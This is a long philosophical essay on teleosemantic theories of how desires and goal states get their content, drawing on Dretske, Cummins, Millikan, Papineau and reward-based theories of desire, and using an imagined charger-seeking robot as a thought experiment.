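The woman crossing the kitchen has not eaten yet, so nothing in her head can indicate, in Dretske's strict sense, that she is eating. If content comes from indication, she may seem unable to represent her goal until she has reached it.

But a state can have the function of indicating something without indicating it now. The function belongs to a type of state, and each occurrence of that type, called a *token*, inherits it. Training the bird to peck at red pellets gave state C its function, so a token of C that occurs tomorrow in an empty cage will still have the content that a red pellet is there.

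Cummins (1996), in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, points out that Dretske's 1986 definition makes sense only for types, because to indicate something is to vary along with it, and a single occurrence cannot vary along with anything. Dretske had already identified such types with concepts in 1983. So the explanation of error partly explains goals too, since both involve a token that has the content F while F is absent.

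### One representation, two roles

The representational theory of mind, on which the same representation can be in the belief box or the desire box, suggests how to get from a mistaken belief to a desire. Combined with indicator functions, it gives an account of goals:

1. A type of state R occurs when F is present, and learning recruits R because it indicates F. R now has the function of indicating F.
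2. A later token of R in the belief role has the content that F obtains, and is false if F does not obtain.
3. Another token of R, in the desire role, has the same content, and F's coming about would satisfy it.

Past instances of F fix the token's content, and the token's present role makes it a desire, so no future event has to cause anything. This extends Dretske's theory, since he explained wanting separately. It is also the opposite of theories that derive a desire's content from its effects.

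Using the same representations for beliefs and goals would make it easier for a creature to stop pursuing a goal once it has reached it. In describing the philosopher Stephen Schiffer's version of the boxes, Cummins remarks that a representation should leave the goal box when the same representation appears in the belief box. A simple match is enough to end the pursuit if both boxes use the same vehicles. With unrelated vehicles, the creature would need another mechanism to connect a wanted pellet with a seen one.

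This doesn't show that simple brains work this way. Millikan (2002), in *A theory of representation to complement TEC*, holds that the most primitive representations state facts and direct action at the same time. The hen's food call is one example. Such a signal has no separate descriptive part that a chick could use first in a belief and later in a desire, so the account applies only to creatures that can separate describing from directing.

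### Why is a desire not a mistake?

Step 1 gives R the function of indicating F, but in step 3 R occurs without F. Elsewhere in the theory, that counts as a failure. If the same were true here, every unsatisfied desire would be a malfunction. But as Cummins puts it, "Falsehood in the goal box is normal". Truths in the goal box are a kind of pathology, because there is no point in pursuing what one already has.

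The problem also affects the correlation that gave R its content. Suppose that perception produces R 100 times, with F present on 90 of them, and that R occurs another 900 times as a desire, always with F absent. Over all its occurrences,

P(F | R) = 90 / 1000 = 0.09.

If F holds a fifth of the time overall, R's occurrence is now evidence against F. But among the tokens of R that perception produced, the probability of F is still 0.9. R therefore cannot have the same indicating function in all its uses.

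We could therefore say that R has the function of indicating F only when perception produces it, so a token of R produced by hunger does not fail to perform its function. But if a state represents what it has the function of indicating, this seems to leave the desire without any content, because R has no such function in the desire role.

The account needs another rule, that a token in the new role keeps the content its type acquired in the old one. This is plausible if the new use depends on the old. For example, if a bird's search ends when the pattern guiding it matches the pattern that perception produces, the guiding pattern is useful only because of what the perceptual pattern indicates. But if two unconnected parts of a brain happened to use the same pattern of firing, there would be no reason to give both patterns the same content, because nothing in the system would make use of the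 match.

### Content and target

Cummins starts from a chess program that is working out the position after a series of moves. It mistakenly represents a different position, which is a stalemate, and so rejects a move for the wrong reason. The representation would have been correct if the program had been working out that other position. The representation's content is what it in fact represents, and its *target* is what the program needed to represent at that point. An error occurs when the target does not fit the content.

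The target depends on the mechanism that produces the representation. A chess program may have a variable called CURRENT_POSITION, whose contents the rest of the program treats as the current position. If the variable contains a representation of some other position, the program makes an error, although the representation itself would be the same anywhere else. Cummins calls a mechanism with the function of representing a particular thing an *intender*. The target depends on what the system is designed to have in a certain place, not on what would happen to bring success, since a program can also succeed by luck.

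On this view, error is different from falsity. Suppose a student has to choose the best description of the finding that people recognise letters more easily in words, or in pronounceable non-words, than alone. A student who remembers only the part about words will choose a true statement but get the answer wrong, because the target was the wider statement. Conversely, someone who assumes a falsehood in order to refute it makes no error. Cummins calls a representation *correct* if it hits its target, and the target need not be anything actual.

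In Cummins's example, Pavlov's dog hears a bell and produces a representation of food. Even if there is no food in the room, the representation is not an error if the mechanism that produced it has the function of representing what to expect. It would be an error if the mechanism's function were to represent the current sound. Similarly, a desire for food does not misrepresent the present, because the present is not its target.

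The distinction also changes what goes into the desire role. The chess program's matrix represents only an arrangement of pieces. Its belief that the position after the moves is a stalemate comes from that matrix together with its target, and no single representation in the program has the whole content. Cummins therefore rejects the assumption that an attitude inherits its content from a representation. A belief that the cat is in the basket could come from a mechanism that represents what is in the basket by producing a representation of the cat, or from one that represents where the cat is by producing a representation of the basket. A goal could also have parts like these, so a robot might have the goal of being on its charger without any inner sentence with that content.

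The target of a desire isn't obvious. Cummins denies that "belief" and "desire" name intenders, since they differ in what the system does with a representation, not in what the representation is aimed at. In some cases a target is easy to find. If a thirsty animal has a mechanism for representing whatever would meet its present need, and the mechanism produces a representation of food, that is an error even if the animal then finds and eats food. But if someone just feels like seeing a film, there may be no independent fact about what the desire should have been for. This isn't a problem here, because a theory can give a desire content without making it possible for the desire to be in error.

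### What a detector's flash can carry

A more serious objection comes from Cummins, who thinks Dretske's definition identifies something closer to a state's target than to its content, because the function of indicating F determines what the state should match. In his own view, a representation represents whatever shares its structure, as a map may share the structure of a network of streets.

By that standard, detectors represent hardly anything. Millikan (2021), in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, discusses Cummins's remark that the simplest detectors just "light up" when their targets are present. A pellet detector and a hawk detector may therefore do the same thing. If the flash keeps any content when it is moved to another part of the system, that content is "disappearingly small", something like a yes. The detector's job determined what the yes was about,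 and that job does not move with the flash. Moving a pellet detector's flash into the desire box would therefore not produce a desire for pellets.

Millikan objects that a shared structure is too easy to find, because any complicated object can stand for any position on a chessboard under some rule. Millikan's answer is to require the mapping rule of the consumer, the mechanism that has to use the representation. Without this restriction, a representation could be correct and yet upside down for its consumer, which might then break down.

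This objection is convincing, but it doesn't make reuse any easier to defend. Millikan thinks beliefs and desires get their content in different ways, and she sees no reason why the same shape should represent the same thing when another part of the system uses it for another purpose. The philosophers disagree about what content is, but on either view, moving a brief burst of activity from one place to another isn't enough to make it a goal.

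### A robot looking for its charger

An imaginary robot has an "on charger" detector, whose output is close to one when the robot is on its charger and close to zero elsewhere. We will assume that the detector has the function of indicating that the robot is on its charger. The battery is low, and the robot is across the room from the charger. Whether anything in the robot represents being on the charger depends on how the robot works, as three designs will illustrate.

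In design (a), the detector only ends the search. A low battery starts the wheels, the robot wanders about, and the wheels stop when the detector's output reaches one. Until then the output is zero, which represents at most that the robot is not on its charger. No token with the content *on charger* occurs until the robot arrives. The type-and-token answer explains how such a token could have its content early, but in this design there is no early token. (One could still say that the low-battery signal is about the charger because it has the function of getting the robot there, but that would be a theory based on effects.)

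A more elaborate version of this design could look purposeful. The robot might follow a wall until it reaches a light, drive towards the light until it bumps into something, and then turn until current flows. Each movement leaves it where the next one will work. Hilbert, in *Content, intention, and explanation*, calls this *chaining*, where the sequence is coherent because the organism's internal structure fits the structure of its surroundings. Hilbert argues that even if Dretske's theory explains individual pieces of behaviour, it has trouble with longer sequences that make sense only in view of a goal. Chaining could explain such sequences without anything representing the goal in advance, though Hilbert thinks it isn't available in every case.

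In design (b), the robot stores a copy of the pattern that its detector receives on the charger and compares it with the present reading. Suppose the pattern has two numbers, one for the voltage at the robot's contacts and one for the strength of a beacon. On the charger they are (1.0, 0.9), and across the room they are (0, 0.2). Adding the differences gives

1.0 + 0.7 = 1.7.

After the robot drives a short way, the reading is (0, 0.5). The total falls to 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.4, so the robot keeps going in that direction. It turns when the total rises and stops when the total is close to zero.

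The stored pattern is a good candidate for a representation of the goal during the search. It is a token of the type that occurs on the charger, and the comparison is useful only because the pattern is of that type. This is the kind of connection that justified carrying content over from one use to another. The stored pattern is not an error, because the robot does not treat it as its present reading. If a fault copied the same pattern into the place for the present reading, it would be an error there, and the robot would stop on the carpet and wait for current that never came.

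The stored pattern could also be a record of the last time the robot charged. It bears on the future because the robot acts to reduce the difference between this pattern and the present one. If the robot used the pattern only to record past events, it would have the same representation but no goal.

Designs (a) and (b) are also hard to distinguish. If the detector's output is a single bit, the stored copy is always 1, and the comparison only checks whether the present output is 1. The stopping circuit in design (a) does that too, and an engineer might build both robots with the same wire. A fixed 1 is hardly a separate vehicle, and it would be odd if whether the robot represents its goal depended on how somebody draws the circuit diagram. The difference is clearer if the stored pattern can change. If someone replaces it with the readings from beside the door, robot (b) will go to the door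 without any rewiring.

In design (c), the robot has a model that predicts what its sensors would register after each of three available actions. The robot feeds these predictions to the detector, which scores them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. The robot takes the third action because its prediction has the highest score. We can treat each score as an estimate of the probability that the robot would be on its charger after that action.

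The detector produces the 0.8 while the robot is still on the carpet. This is not a mistake, because the score's target is the state that would follow the third action. The score would be misleading if that action usually took the robot under the sofa. So a detector that learned only from actual arrivals at the charger can help to represent an arrival that has not happened.

In *Nonnatural Mental Representation*, Piccinini (2020) makes a similar proposal, that a system represents what is not actual by simulating it offline (separately from its current sensory input) and tracking how the simulation differs from the actual environment. The robot has to do both, because if it didn't track the difference, it would treat a simulated arrival as a real one and stop where it was.

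The detector's function determines what the scores are about, but the scores are only forecasts. Being on the charger is a goal because of the rule the robot uses to choose an action. If we changed the rule so that the robot took the action with the lowest score, it would take the first action and avoid the charger, even though the model, the detector and all three scores would be the same.

It is hard to point to the representation of the goal in this design. If all three scores had been 0.1, the robot would still be looking for its charger, even though none of its predicted states was much like being at the charger. The scores would still be about the charger, but each estimates how likely an outcome is to be the goal, and none simply stands for the goal. Design (b) has a separate, lasting item that stands for the goal. Design (c) is better at representing future events, but its goal may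 consist only in the detector and the rule together.

Design (c) also makes it more important to know what the detector represents. Suppose a radiator would produce the same readings as the charger, but the robot never touched it in training. The training record then fits both *on charger* and *at something that gives these readings*. Robot (a) may never come across the radiator, but robot (c) searches possible outcomes for a high score, and its model may well predict one for touching the radiator.

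### Goals nobody has ever reached

All these designs rely on earlier occasions when the robot was on its charger, but many human goals have no such history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John, who wants to bury his broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree. He has never done this, and presumably nobody in his family has either. The example is an objection to theories that derive a desire's content from the effect it has the function of producing, but it applies equally to indicator functions, because no state of John's has ever indicated that his phone was under a magnolia.

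The usual answer is that John's desire has familiar parts. He has come across phones, trees and holes, and the states that represent them could have acquired their functions then. The new combination gets its content from the parts and how they are arranged. The encyclopedia suggests that Papineau could give a similar answer, in which the parts get their contents from their roles in basic beliefs and desires, but adds that the details would need spelling out.

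Robot (b) can do something like this if we give it a light sensor and ignore the beacon. Its charger has always stood in a dark hall, where the voltage and light readings are (1, 0.1). By the window they are (0, 0.9). If someone stores the pattern (1, 0.9), the robot has the goal of charging in a bright place, although its sensors have never produced that pattern. It won't find such a place until someone moves the charger to the window or turns on a light in the hall.

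Adding features together in this way is not enough for John. Active states for *phone*, *tree* and *under* don't determine whether the phone is to go under the tree or the tree under the phone. Their arrangement has to affect the content. Millikan makes a related point about sentences. "John loves Jane" and "Jane loves John" contain the same words, but the change in order corresponds to a change in who loves whom. As with the bees' dances, the important correspondence is between changes in the representation and changes in what it represents.

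A system like this can represent far more than it has encountered. Twenty things and five relations, each holding between two different things, allow 20 × 19 × 5 = 1,900 possible arrangements. A creature might learn how the arrangements work from a few dozen of them and then represent the rest. But something has to determine that its way of combining parts applies to new cases as it did to the old ones. Martínez's doubt about unusual beliefs applies here, because a history of ordinary combinations may fit more than one rule for extraordinary ones.

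According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan holds that a state that has never occurred before can still have a function, which it derives from the mechanism that produced it. An octopus, for example, has mechanisms whose function is to camouflage it. If it settles on an unfamiliar seabed and its skin takes on a new pattern, that pattern has the function of hiding it there. A new desire might likewise derive a function from the mechanism that formed it.

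Desires built out of parts can even be for goals that nobody could reach. No one has squared the circle, but people have drawn squares and circles and compared their areas, so somebody can want to do it. A thought can also have familiar parts when the thing it is supposedly about does not exist. Young (2012), in *Grounding Mental Content*, notes that a child may wonder what Santa Claus will bring, and that such thoughts can still lead to further thoughts, desires and actions. On Young's view, the mind as a whole has to be in contact with reality, through its dealings with the world over time, and single thoughts can then be empty without harm. However, Young rejects Dretske's account of this contact and argues that causal structures alone cannot make a state be about anything.

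Sometimes a part has no suitable history either. In *Covariance II*, Cummins imagines a girl, Broomhilda, whose tribe needs a mouse for a potion. Mice are so rare that she has never seen one, and she learns to catch them by practising on shrews. The only difference she knows of is that mice work in the potion and shrews don't. Cummins says that her internal state represents mice, although only shrews have ever caused it. If past instances fix the content, it should represent shrews. One could reply that her goal is to catch an animal that looks like the shrews and works in the potion. That seems right, but she knows about the potion from what people told her, so her goal depends on language as well as on anything like a mouse detector.

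Other concepts, such as the encyclopedia's example of quarks, are difficult because what they represent is never absent. Quarks are everywhere, so their presence is certain with or without a signal, and on Dretske's definition nothing can carry the information that some are present. People can still think about quarks, perhaps as the things that make up protons, but they must have learned of them from theories and instruments.

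The future presents the opposite difficulty because it is never present. Millikan and others have pointed out that thoughts about tomorrow are never caused by tomorrow. Combining simpler representations doesn't seem to help if one of them has to represent *tomorrow*. This difficulty affects goals in general, since wanting something normally means wanting it to happen later.

Robot (c) does not need a detector for the future. The numbers in its predicted readings could also describe the present. They concern what will happen after an action because of their place in the model, much as the chess program's matrix concerns the position after certain moves because of the variable that contains it. That place can get its function from learning, if the robot corrects its predictions as Buckner's model of the hippocampus does. The next moment never causes the prediction about it, but earlier predictions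 led to corrections when the moments they were about arrived.

This works for intervals short enough for the robot to check. Someone who wants her grandchildren to see the next century has never had a prediction about a century corrected. She could still represent the next century by combining parts. She has lived through many pairs of consecutive days, so she can learn how one day relates to the next and apply that relation to today, then to the result, and so on. But this requires representations of days and of the relation between them, as well as a way to apply that relation to a day she has never seen, and a detector that only lights up provides none of these.

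## Can a goal state get its content from what it is supposed to bring about?

A heart has the function of pumping blood because of what earlier hearts did, even though the pumping comes after the contraction that causes it. A desire's goal also comes after the desire, so perhaps the desire's content is the effect it has the function of producing. On this view, the desire of the woman on her way to the fridge would be a desire to eat because earlier desires of that type led to eating, which is why she has such desires now. It could have this content even if nothing in her had ever indicated that she was eating.

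Sinclair (2012), in *Metaethics, Teleosemantics and the Function of Moral Judgements*, gives the usual formula: a state has the directive content p if its function is to bring it about that p. Philosophers commonly accept this formula whether they derive a belief's content from what the belief indicates or from how the system uses it. Dretske's account of desire is similar, but relies on how a desire affects learning.

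### What makes food a reward

When a rat learns to press a lever for food, Lockery and Stich note, the reward depends on two things: the light must be on, and the rat must press. It also matters that the rat is hungry, since food would do little to train a rat that had just eaten its fill. In the fifth chapter of *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske makes this the basis of desire. A motivational state such as hunger makes a certain result reinforcing, and that result is what the desire is for. The learning then goes like this:

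1. The rat is in a motivational state D, which makes food reinforcing. The light comes on and produces C, a state that indicates the light.
2. The rat happens to press the lever (movement M), and food arrives (result R).
3. Because the rat is in state D, R strengthens the link between C and M.
4. From then on, C and D together tend to cause M.

The rat presses because it takes the light to be on and wants food. C's content is the condition in which pressing was rewarded, and D's content is the reward.

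Suppose a second rat learns the same task while thirsty, with water as the reward. Both rats press the same lever when the same light comes on, and in both C represents the light. But food built the link in the first rat and water in the second, so they want different things. If both can now drink as much as they like, only the second should lose interest in the lever.

Hunger is a desire for food, even though it may well indicate an empty stomach, so D does not get its content from what it indicates. As Ludwig describes it, Dretske's "pure" desire for R is the tendency for R to build such links. A newborn animal that has never fed could therefore want milk, and the duplicate from the swamp would want food from her first moment, although on Dretske's theory she would have no beliefs about where to find it.

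Ludwig objects that this tendency is sensitive only to stimuli that reach the animal. If a calorie-free sweetener strengthens the link as well as sugar does, the rat's desire seems to be for a sweet taste, or even for some signal in its brain, rather than for food. This is the distality problem again, applied to the results of an action instead of what prompts it.

### Rewards received and rewards expected

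The philosopher Timothy Schroeder turned Dretske's suggestion into a full theory and later developed it with Nomy Arpaly. According to the theory, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), to desire p is to use representations of p to drive reward-based learning.

Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, explains the kind of learning involved. The brain's reward system continually computes how much reward the animal is receiving and how much it can expect next, then subtracts the expected amount from the amount that arrives. If the expected reward is 0.5 and the actual reward is 0.8, the difference is +0.3, and the behaviour that led to it becomes more likely. If the actual reward is only 0.2, the difference is −0.3, and the behaviour becomes less likely.

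In Arpaly and Schroeder's example, Juan is learning to dance. He steps back as his partner approaches, and she smiles. If his brain responds with a positive learning signal, he wants her to smile, or wants the approval that her smile expresses. He can want this even when he is asleep, because the desire consists in his brain being organised so that a representation of her approval would help to produce a reward signal.

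The reward theory separates desires from mere habits. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across, without enjoying it or seeing any point in it. He is disposed to turn on radios, but it seems wrong to say he wants to. According to the reward theory, he doesn't want to unless radios being on also drives his learning.

Schroeder's formula also helps with Ludwig's objection. Juan's learning depends on a representation of approval, so his desire can be for approval rather than for a pattern of light on his retina. The reward system explains what makes the state a desire, but not why the representation is about approval. That content comes from elsewhere, perhaps from the function of indicating approval. In this respect the reward theory is closer to the account on which a desire gets its content from a detector than to Sinclair's formula.

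Pober accepts that desires are states of the reward system but thinks Arpaly and Schroeder picked out the wrong states. Suppose Marge has never tasted frog legs and the thought of eating them disgusts her, but she tries one out of politeness and loves it. If a desire is whatever makes something count as a reward when it arrives, Marge apparently wanted frog legs before her first bite. Pober instead identifies desires with expectations of reward, so Marge begins to want frog legs when her reward system starts predicting that they will be rewarding.

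Arpaly and Schroeder distinguish wanting a kind of thing for its own sake from wanting a particular instance of it, so they could reply that Marge may always have wanted that sort of taste and has only now found out that frog legs have it. This seems reasonable for tastes, but it implies that people can very easily have desires they know nothing about.

The choice matters for addiction, where the reward system persistently predicts more reward than the drug delivers. Arpaly and Schroeder treat this as a faulty prediction, separate from what the addict wants for its own sake, and conclude that addiction can reduce moral responsibility. If desires are themselves these predictions, as Pober holds, their argument fails. Both sides rely on disputed neuroscience, since some researchers question whether the brain circuits that Schroeder identifies compute reward.

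The encyclopedia's entry mentions a stranger consequence, that a creature unable to move or feel could have desires as long as it could represent things and learn from rewards. There may also be more than one kind of state to explain. Carruthers (2025) argues in *Pleasure and Desire* that many philosophers conflate affective desires, which are closely connected with pleasure, with goal states, which are quite distinct. A woman might crave the cake in the fridge while her goal is to save it for her guests. A theory of what we find rewarding could correctly explain her craving without explaining her goal.

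### Desires first, then beliefs

Learning by reward also seems too narrow a basis for much of what people do. When Andrew Melnyk objected that Dretske's account could not cover novel behaviour, Dretske (1996) replied in *How Reasons Explain Behaviour* that it could be extended, and that the sixth chapter of his book was about this. Ludwig's point about the flexibility of behaviour also implies that a desire can't be just a tendency to link one indicator with one movement.

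Papineau (1993), in *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, starts from beliefs and desires that already combine in this way. Functions are always a matter of effects, he argues, and a belief has no effects of its own. The belief that there is food in the fridge sends a hungry woman to the kitchen, but it might keep someone on a diet out of it. A desire does have a characteristic result, so Papineau explains desires first:

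1. A desire's satisfaction condition is the effect that it is the desire's biological purpose to produce. Natural selection or learning favoured the ability to form such desires because they had that effect.
2. A belief's truth condition is the condition that guarantees that actions based on the belief will satisfy the desires it is acting with.

The woman's desire has the function of getting her food. Together with some internal state B, it sends her to the fridge. Going there will get her food if there is food in the fridge, so B is the belief that there is food in the fridge. The cause of B makes no difference to its content. Papineau, in *Is Representation Rife?*, imagines a forgetful person who goes to the fridge for ice-cream because of what used to be in it. This person still believes that there is ice-cream in the fridge now, even if beliefs of this kind usually come from out-of-date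 information.

Step 2 alone cannot settle what the woman wants and believes. It would fit equally well if she wanted a corkscrew and B were the belief that there is a corkscrew in the fridge, since opening the fridge would get her a corkscrew if that belief were true. Papineau compares the problem to solving one equation with two unknowns. The history in step 1 settles one of the unknowns, the content of the desire, because such desires persisted by getting people food, not corkscrews.

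The walk also depends on other beliefs, such as that the fridge is in the kitchen. Papineau handles this by considering all her beliefs together, like a set of simultaneous equations. When she goes to the kitchen to defrost the fridge, she succeeds only if the fridge is there. When she goes for food, the fridge must also have food in it. B plays a part only on the second occasion, so it contributes the condition that there is food in the fridge.

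A further difficulty is that some false beliefs are useful. Evolution may have disposed people to believe they won't get hurt in a fight they can't avoid, so that they don't flinch. If the belief has the function of occurring then, its truth condition would seem to include cases in which the fighter does get hurt. Papineau replies that keeping someone fighting is a special purpose, and that content depends only on a belief's normal purpose of helping to satisfy desires. His character Cuthbert Coward wants above all to stay unhurt, and joins the battle because he believes he won't be hurt. If he is wounded, the belief has kept him fighting but has not helped to satisfy his desire.

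This is a good answer, but it depends on Cuthbert's desire already having a content. Even if all of a person's beliefs are true, an action can fail because of something she has no belief about, such as a lack of oxygen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Papineau's account of belief needs a further change to deal with this, and it is unclear what that should be.

### From food to fitness

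If the content of a belief depends on the content of a desire, any vagueness in the desire will spread to the belief. The desire for food leads to bodily movements, then to eating, then to nutrients in the blood, and finally to greater fitness. Selection favoured the desire because of all these effects, so any of them could be what the desire is supposed to produce. Papineau calls such a series a "concertina" of functions.

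People plainly want particular effects in the chain that leads from behaviour to reproduction. Someone may keep eating chocolate even though she knows it doesn't improve her chances of leaving descendants. Papineau suggests that natural selection gave us desires for food, warmth and sex, rather than a single desire to reproduce, because our ancestors could not have worked out how to satisfy that single desire. This explains why specific desires are useful, but it doesn't explain how a history of selection gives a desire its specific content.

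Papineau answers that a desire's content is its *specific function*, an idea from Neander that he also applied to the frog's prey-catching system. An item's specific function is the one whose failure would show that this item, and not another, is malfunctioning. Papineau says that a desire for sex has the function of leading to conception as well as to sexual activity. But a failure to conceive may be due to a problem with the reproductive organs, and only a lack of sexual activity shows that the desire itself is malfunctioning.

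However, someone may want sex and find no willing partner, or the woman may want food when her flatmate has emptied the fridge, without either desire being defective. Her desire would clearly be defective only if it failed to make her choose what she believes will get her food. But that choice comes too early in the causal chain to be her goal, and we can't describe it without using the contents we wanted to explain.

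Papineau could ask instead what the desire brings about when everything else it depends on is in place. But if that includes healthy reproductive organs, conception will often follow too. He needs a reason to include a willing partner but not healthy organs. The encyclopedia reports that it is controversial whether specific functions fully remove the indeterminacy, and cites Schulte's criticism.

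In a footnote to *Is Representation Rife?*, Papineau nearly concedes the point. If we treat beliefs about possible sexual partners as parts of a larger system for conceiving children, they become beliefs about possible co-parents. He says that to get determinate contents, we must consider only a state's place among beliefs and desires. This gives the right results, but something about beliefs and desires has to justify the restriction.

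The way people plan may be part of the justification. Someone who wants sex but not children will use contraception, while someone who wants a child will not. They may do many of the same things, but they choose between plans by looking for different outcomes. This distinguishes the two desires without appealing to which effect comes first, but it relies on each person's ability to represent the outcome in advance, and the content of that representation also needs an explanation.

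### Desires with no record of success

The hardest cases for the function-based view are desires for things that such desires have never produced. John's desire to bury his phone under a magnolia is new, and the usual reply is that he has built it from familiar parts. A desire to die has no history of rewards, and natural selection would hardly favour it for achieving its aim. Wanting sunny weather does nothing to make it sunny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire adds wanting pi to be a rational number, wanting never to have been born, and wanting a committee to decide in one's favour regardless of what one does.

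One could call these states wishes instead of desires. That works well enough for pi but is less convincing for the weather. A farmer who wants rain and a farmer who wants a tractor seem to be in the same kind of state, and the first would also act if somebody offered a reliable way to make rain. A second reply, building on this, is that such desires do dispose people to act, even though sensible people rarely act on them. But a state can dispose someone to act without having the function of producing the result, and no past desire for rain has been favoured because it made it rain.

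Papineau can again appeal to familiar parts. The concept of rain may get its content from its role in simpler beliefs and desires, such as the belief that makes someone go back for an umbrella. The farmer can then use the same concept in a desire. If so, the desire's content comes partly from what the concept does in beliefs, even though the theory started from desires. This is much like moving a representation from the belief role to the desire role.

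The learning-based theories can explain desires about the weather more easily. If sunshine during a picnic makes someone more inclined to organise picnics, it reinforces organising them, even though the picnic didn't cause the sunshine. On Dretske's account, that person can want sunshine without ever having caused any. The desire to die is still a problem, because the person can't learn anything once it is satisfied. Schroeder's version requires only that a *representation* of the outcome drive learning, so it might even allow someone to want pi to be rational. A report that pi is rational would just need to have the right effect on the person's reward system, and the report need not be true.

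### Describing and directing at once

A belief's effect on behaviour depends on the desires it combines with, whereas the signal that makes a frog snap has an effect of its own. Papineau cites evidence that frogs have separate channels for catching prey, avoiding obstacles and escaping threats, and that damage to the visual system can disable one while sparing the others. The prey signal leads only to turning and snapping, so one can read it as an instruction to snap. Since snapping succeeds only in certain circumstances, one can also read the signal as a description of those circumstances.

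Millikan calls a state with both descriptive and directive content a *pushmi-pullyu* representation, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. Sinclair shows how one state can have both. A bee's dance has the function of sending other bees to nectar, which gives it directive content. It does this by corresponding to the nectar's position, which gives it descriptive content. The hen's food call works the same way.

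Nothing in a chick could use one content of the hen's call without the other, so a pushmi-pullyu state is not just a belief and a desire that happen to occur together. This holds even though a person can believe that there is food somewhere without wanting to go there. Sinclair also grants that we can imagine a state with only one of the two contents.

If having the function of producing an effect were enough for directive content, such content would be very common. Genes have the function of causing cells to make proteins, so a gene would represent the protein it is supposed to produce. Papineau thinks this would make the word "representation" useless, because every item with a function would represent that function. He counts a state as a serious representation only if it helps fit behaviour to circumstances, as the frog's signal does and, in his view, the gene does not.

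Even a signal that does this may not be an instruction. In *Directive Content*, Butlin (2021) asks what makes a state an instruction to its consumer to perform an action, rather than a description of the action as having a certain value. Butlin argues that support for the "Liberal View", which might seem the default answer, is less decisive than it first appears, and that a stricter alternative has much in its favour.

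Suppose a rat's brain assigns a number to each available action, and the rat takes the action with the highest number. Pressing the lever gets 0.8 and grooming gets 0.3, so the rat presses. The 0.8 state caused the press, and learning may have favoured it for causing presses that led to food. By Sinclair's formula, it seems to be an instruction to press. Now a piece of cheese appears, and going to it gets 0.9, so the rat goes to the cheese instead. If the 0.8 state was an instruction, the rat has disobeyed it. But nothing has gone wrong, and 0.8 may still be a good estimate of what pressing would bring. This favours reading the state as a description.

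The function of the whole arrangement does not settle whether the state is an instruction to press or a description of the value of pressing, because the arrangement is useful both for making the rat press and for stopping it from pressing when there is something better to do. An instruction could also be conditional, such as *press unless something scores higher*, and it is hard to say how that differs from a description of the action's value together with a rule for choosing.

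### Two accounts of one robot

The function-based and detector-based accounts differ on the robot that was looking for its charger. In the simplest design, the "on charger" detector did not fire until the robot arrived, so on the detector-based account nothing represented the goal during the search. But if engineers kept this design because the low-battery signal got earlier robots to their chargers, that signal has the function of getting the robot there, and by Sinclair's formula it represents the goal from the start. It may also represent that the battery is low, which would make it a pushmi-pullyu state.

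The two accounts agree about the second design, in which the robot compared its present readings with a stored pattern. Patterns of this type occur when the robot is on the charger, and using the stored one brings the robot there.

If somebody replaces the stored pattern with the readings from beside the door, no earlier use of the new pattern has brought a robot to the door. A defender of the function-based account can say that the comparing mechanism has the function of bringing about whatever matches the stored pattern, and that the new pattern gets its function from that mechanism, as an octopus's new camouflage gets its function from the mechanism that produces it. But the comparing mechanism can give the pattern the function of getting the robot to the door only because the pattern already corresponds to being at the door.

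The pattern in turn stands for a goal because the mechanism that uses it has the function of bringing the robot's readings closer to it. If the pattern were used differently, it could be a mere record or a warning of a place to avoid. So in a robot of this kind, the pattern's connection with a place determines which outcome it represents, and the mechanism's function makes that outcome a goal. This combination would also help identify which effect in a chain is the goal. Reaching the charger leads to a full battery and a longer working life, but the robot compares its readings only with those it would get on the charger.

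The two sources of content can also assign different goals. Suppose the stored pattern records only the brightness of a lamp, and engineers kept the design because there was always a charger under the lamp. The pattern corresponds to being near a bright lamp, while its use has the function of getting the robot charged. If somebody moves only the lamp to the cellar, the robot will go there and stop, with its battery still running down. It has then reached its goal on the detector-based account but not on the function-based one. Pietroski's example of the kimu, which like to look at red and so escape their predators, raises the same question about desires.

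Dretske's account could support either answer, depending on what trains the robot. If brightness alone strengthens the links that lead to the lamp, the robot wants brightness, and it will keep going to the cellar. If the links grow stronger only when current flows, the robot wants to charge, and after a few wasted trips the links will weaken and it will start looking elsewhere.

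## When does a state that drives behaviour represent a goal at all?

Having the function of bringing something about does not seem to be enough for a state to represent it as a goal. If it were, the heart's contractions would represent a goal, since their function is to send oxygen and nutrients around the body. But as Carolyn Price remarks in a passage Ward quotes, it would be very unnatural to describe the heart as telling the blood to distribute them. The robot's low-battery signal raises the same doubt, since it may start the wheels just as a key starts a car. So before asking which goal a state represents, we need a way to tell whether it represents one at all.

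### The job description challenge

William Ramsey calls this task the *job description challenge*. Suppose a biologist calls a structure in an organism a pump but, when asked how it works as one, says that it absorbs a certain chemical. We would object that this sounds like a sponge. Ramsey (2007) argues in *Demands on a representational theory* that anyone who calls an internal state a representation should likewise be able to say what it does that makes it one. The answer has to be in causal or computational terms, and the state's content must be relevant to what it does.

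To explain why a state is a representation, we need to explain how it is used as well as how it got its content. A compass needle serves as a representation because its position informs a traveller. Someone could understand why the needle lines up with magnetic north without knowing that people use compasses to find their way. There is no traveller inside a brain, so something else has to use the state as a traveller uses the needle.

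An account of representation explains too little if it relies on an inner reader. Ramsey thinks Millikan's account has this problem because she never makes clear how one part of a brain could consume a representation. An account is too permissive if it requires only that a state respond to one thing and cause another, since representations would then be everywhere. Ramsey thinks this is where Dretske goes wrong, because he "over-reduced" representation to conditions that have nothing to do with it. He also complains that scientists now use the word "representation" so loosely that a purely mechanical theory of the mind has become almost inconceivable, because any inner state it mentioned would count as representing something.

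### Are detectors more than links in a chain?

Dretske held that when learning gives a state control over behaviour because of what it indicates, the state acquires the job of indicating it. Ramsey denies that this follows. Ganson's *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* reports Ramsey's example of a man who plants a tree in a particular spot because a tree there makes shade on his porch more likely on sunny afternoons. The tree's job is to cast the shade, not to indicate it. Similarly, the movement of a gun's firing pin is good evidence that someone has pulled the trigger, but the pin only passes on the force. Ramsey thinks detectors in the brain may do no more than this.

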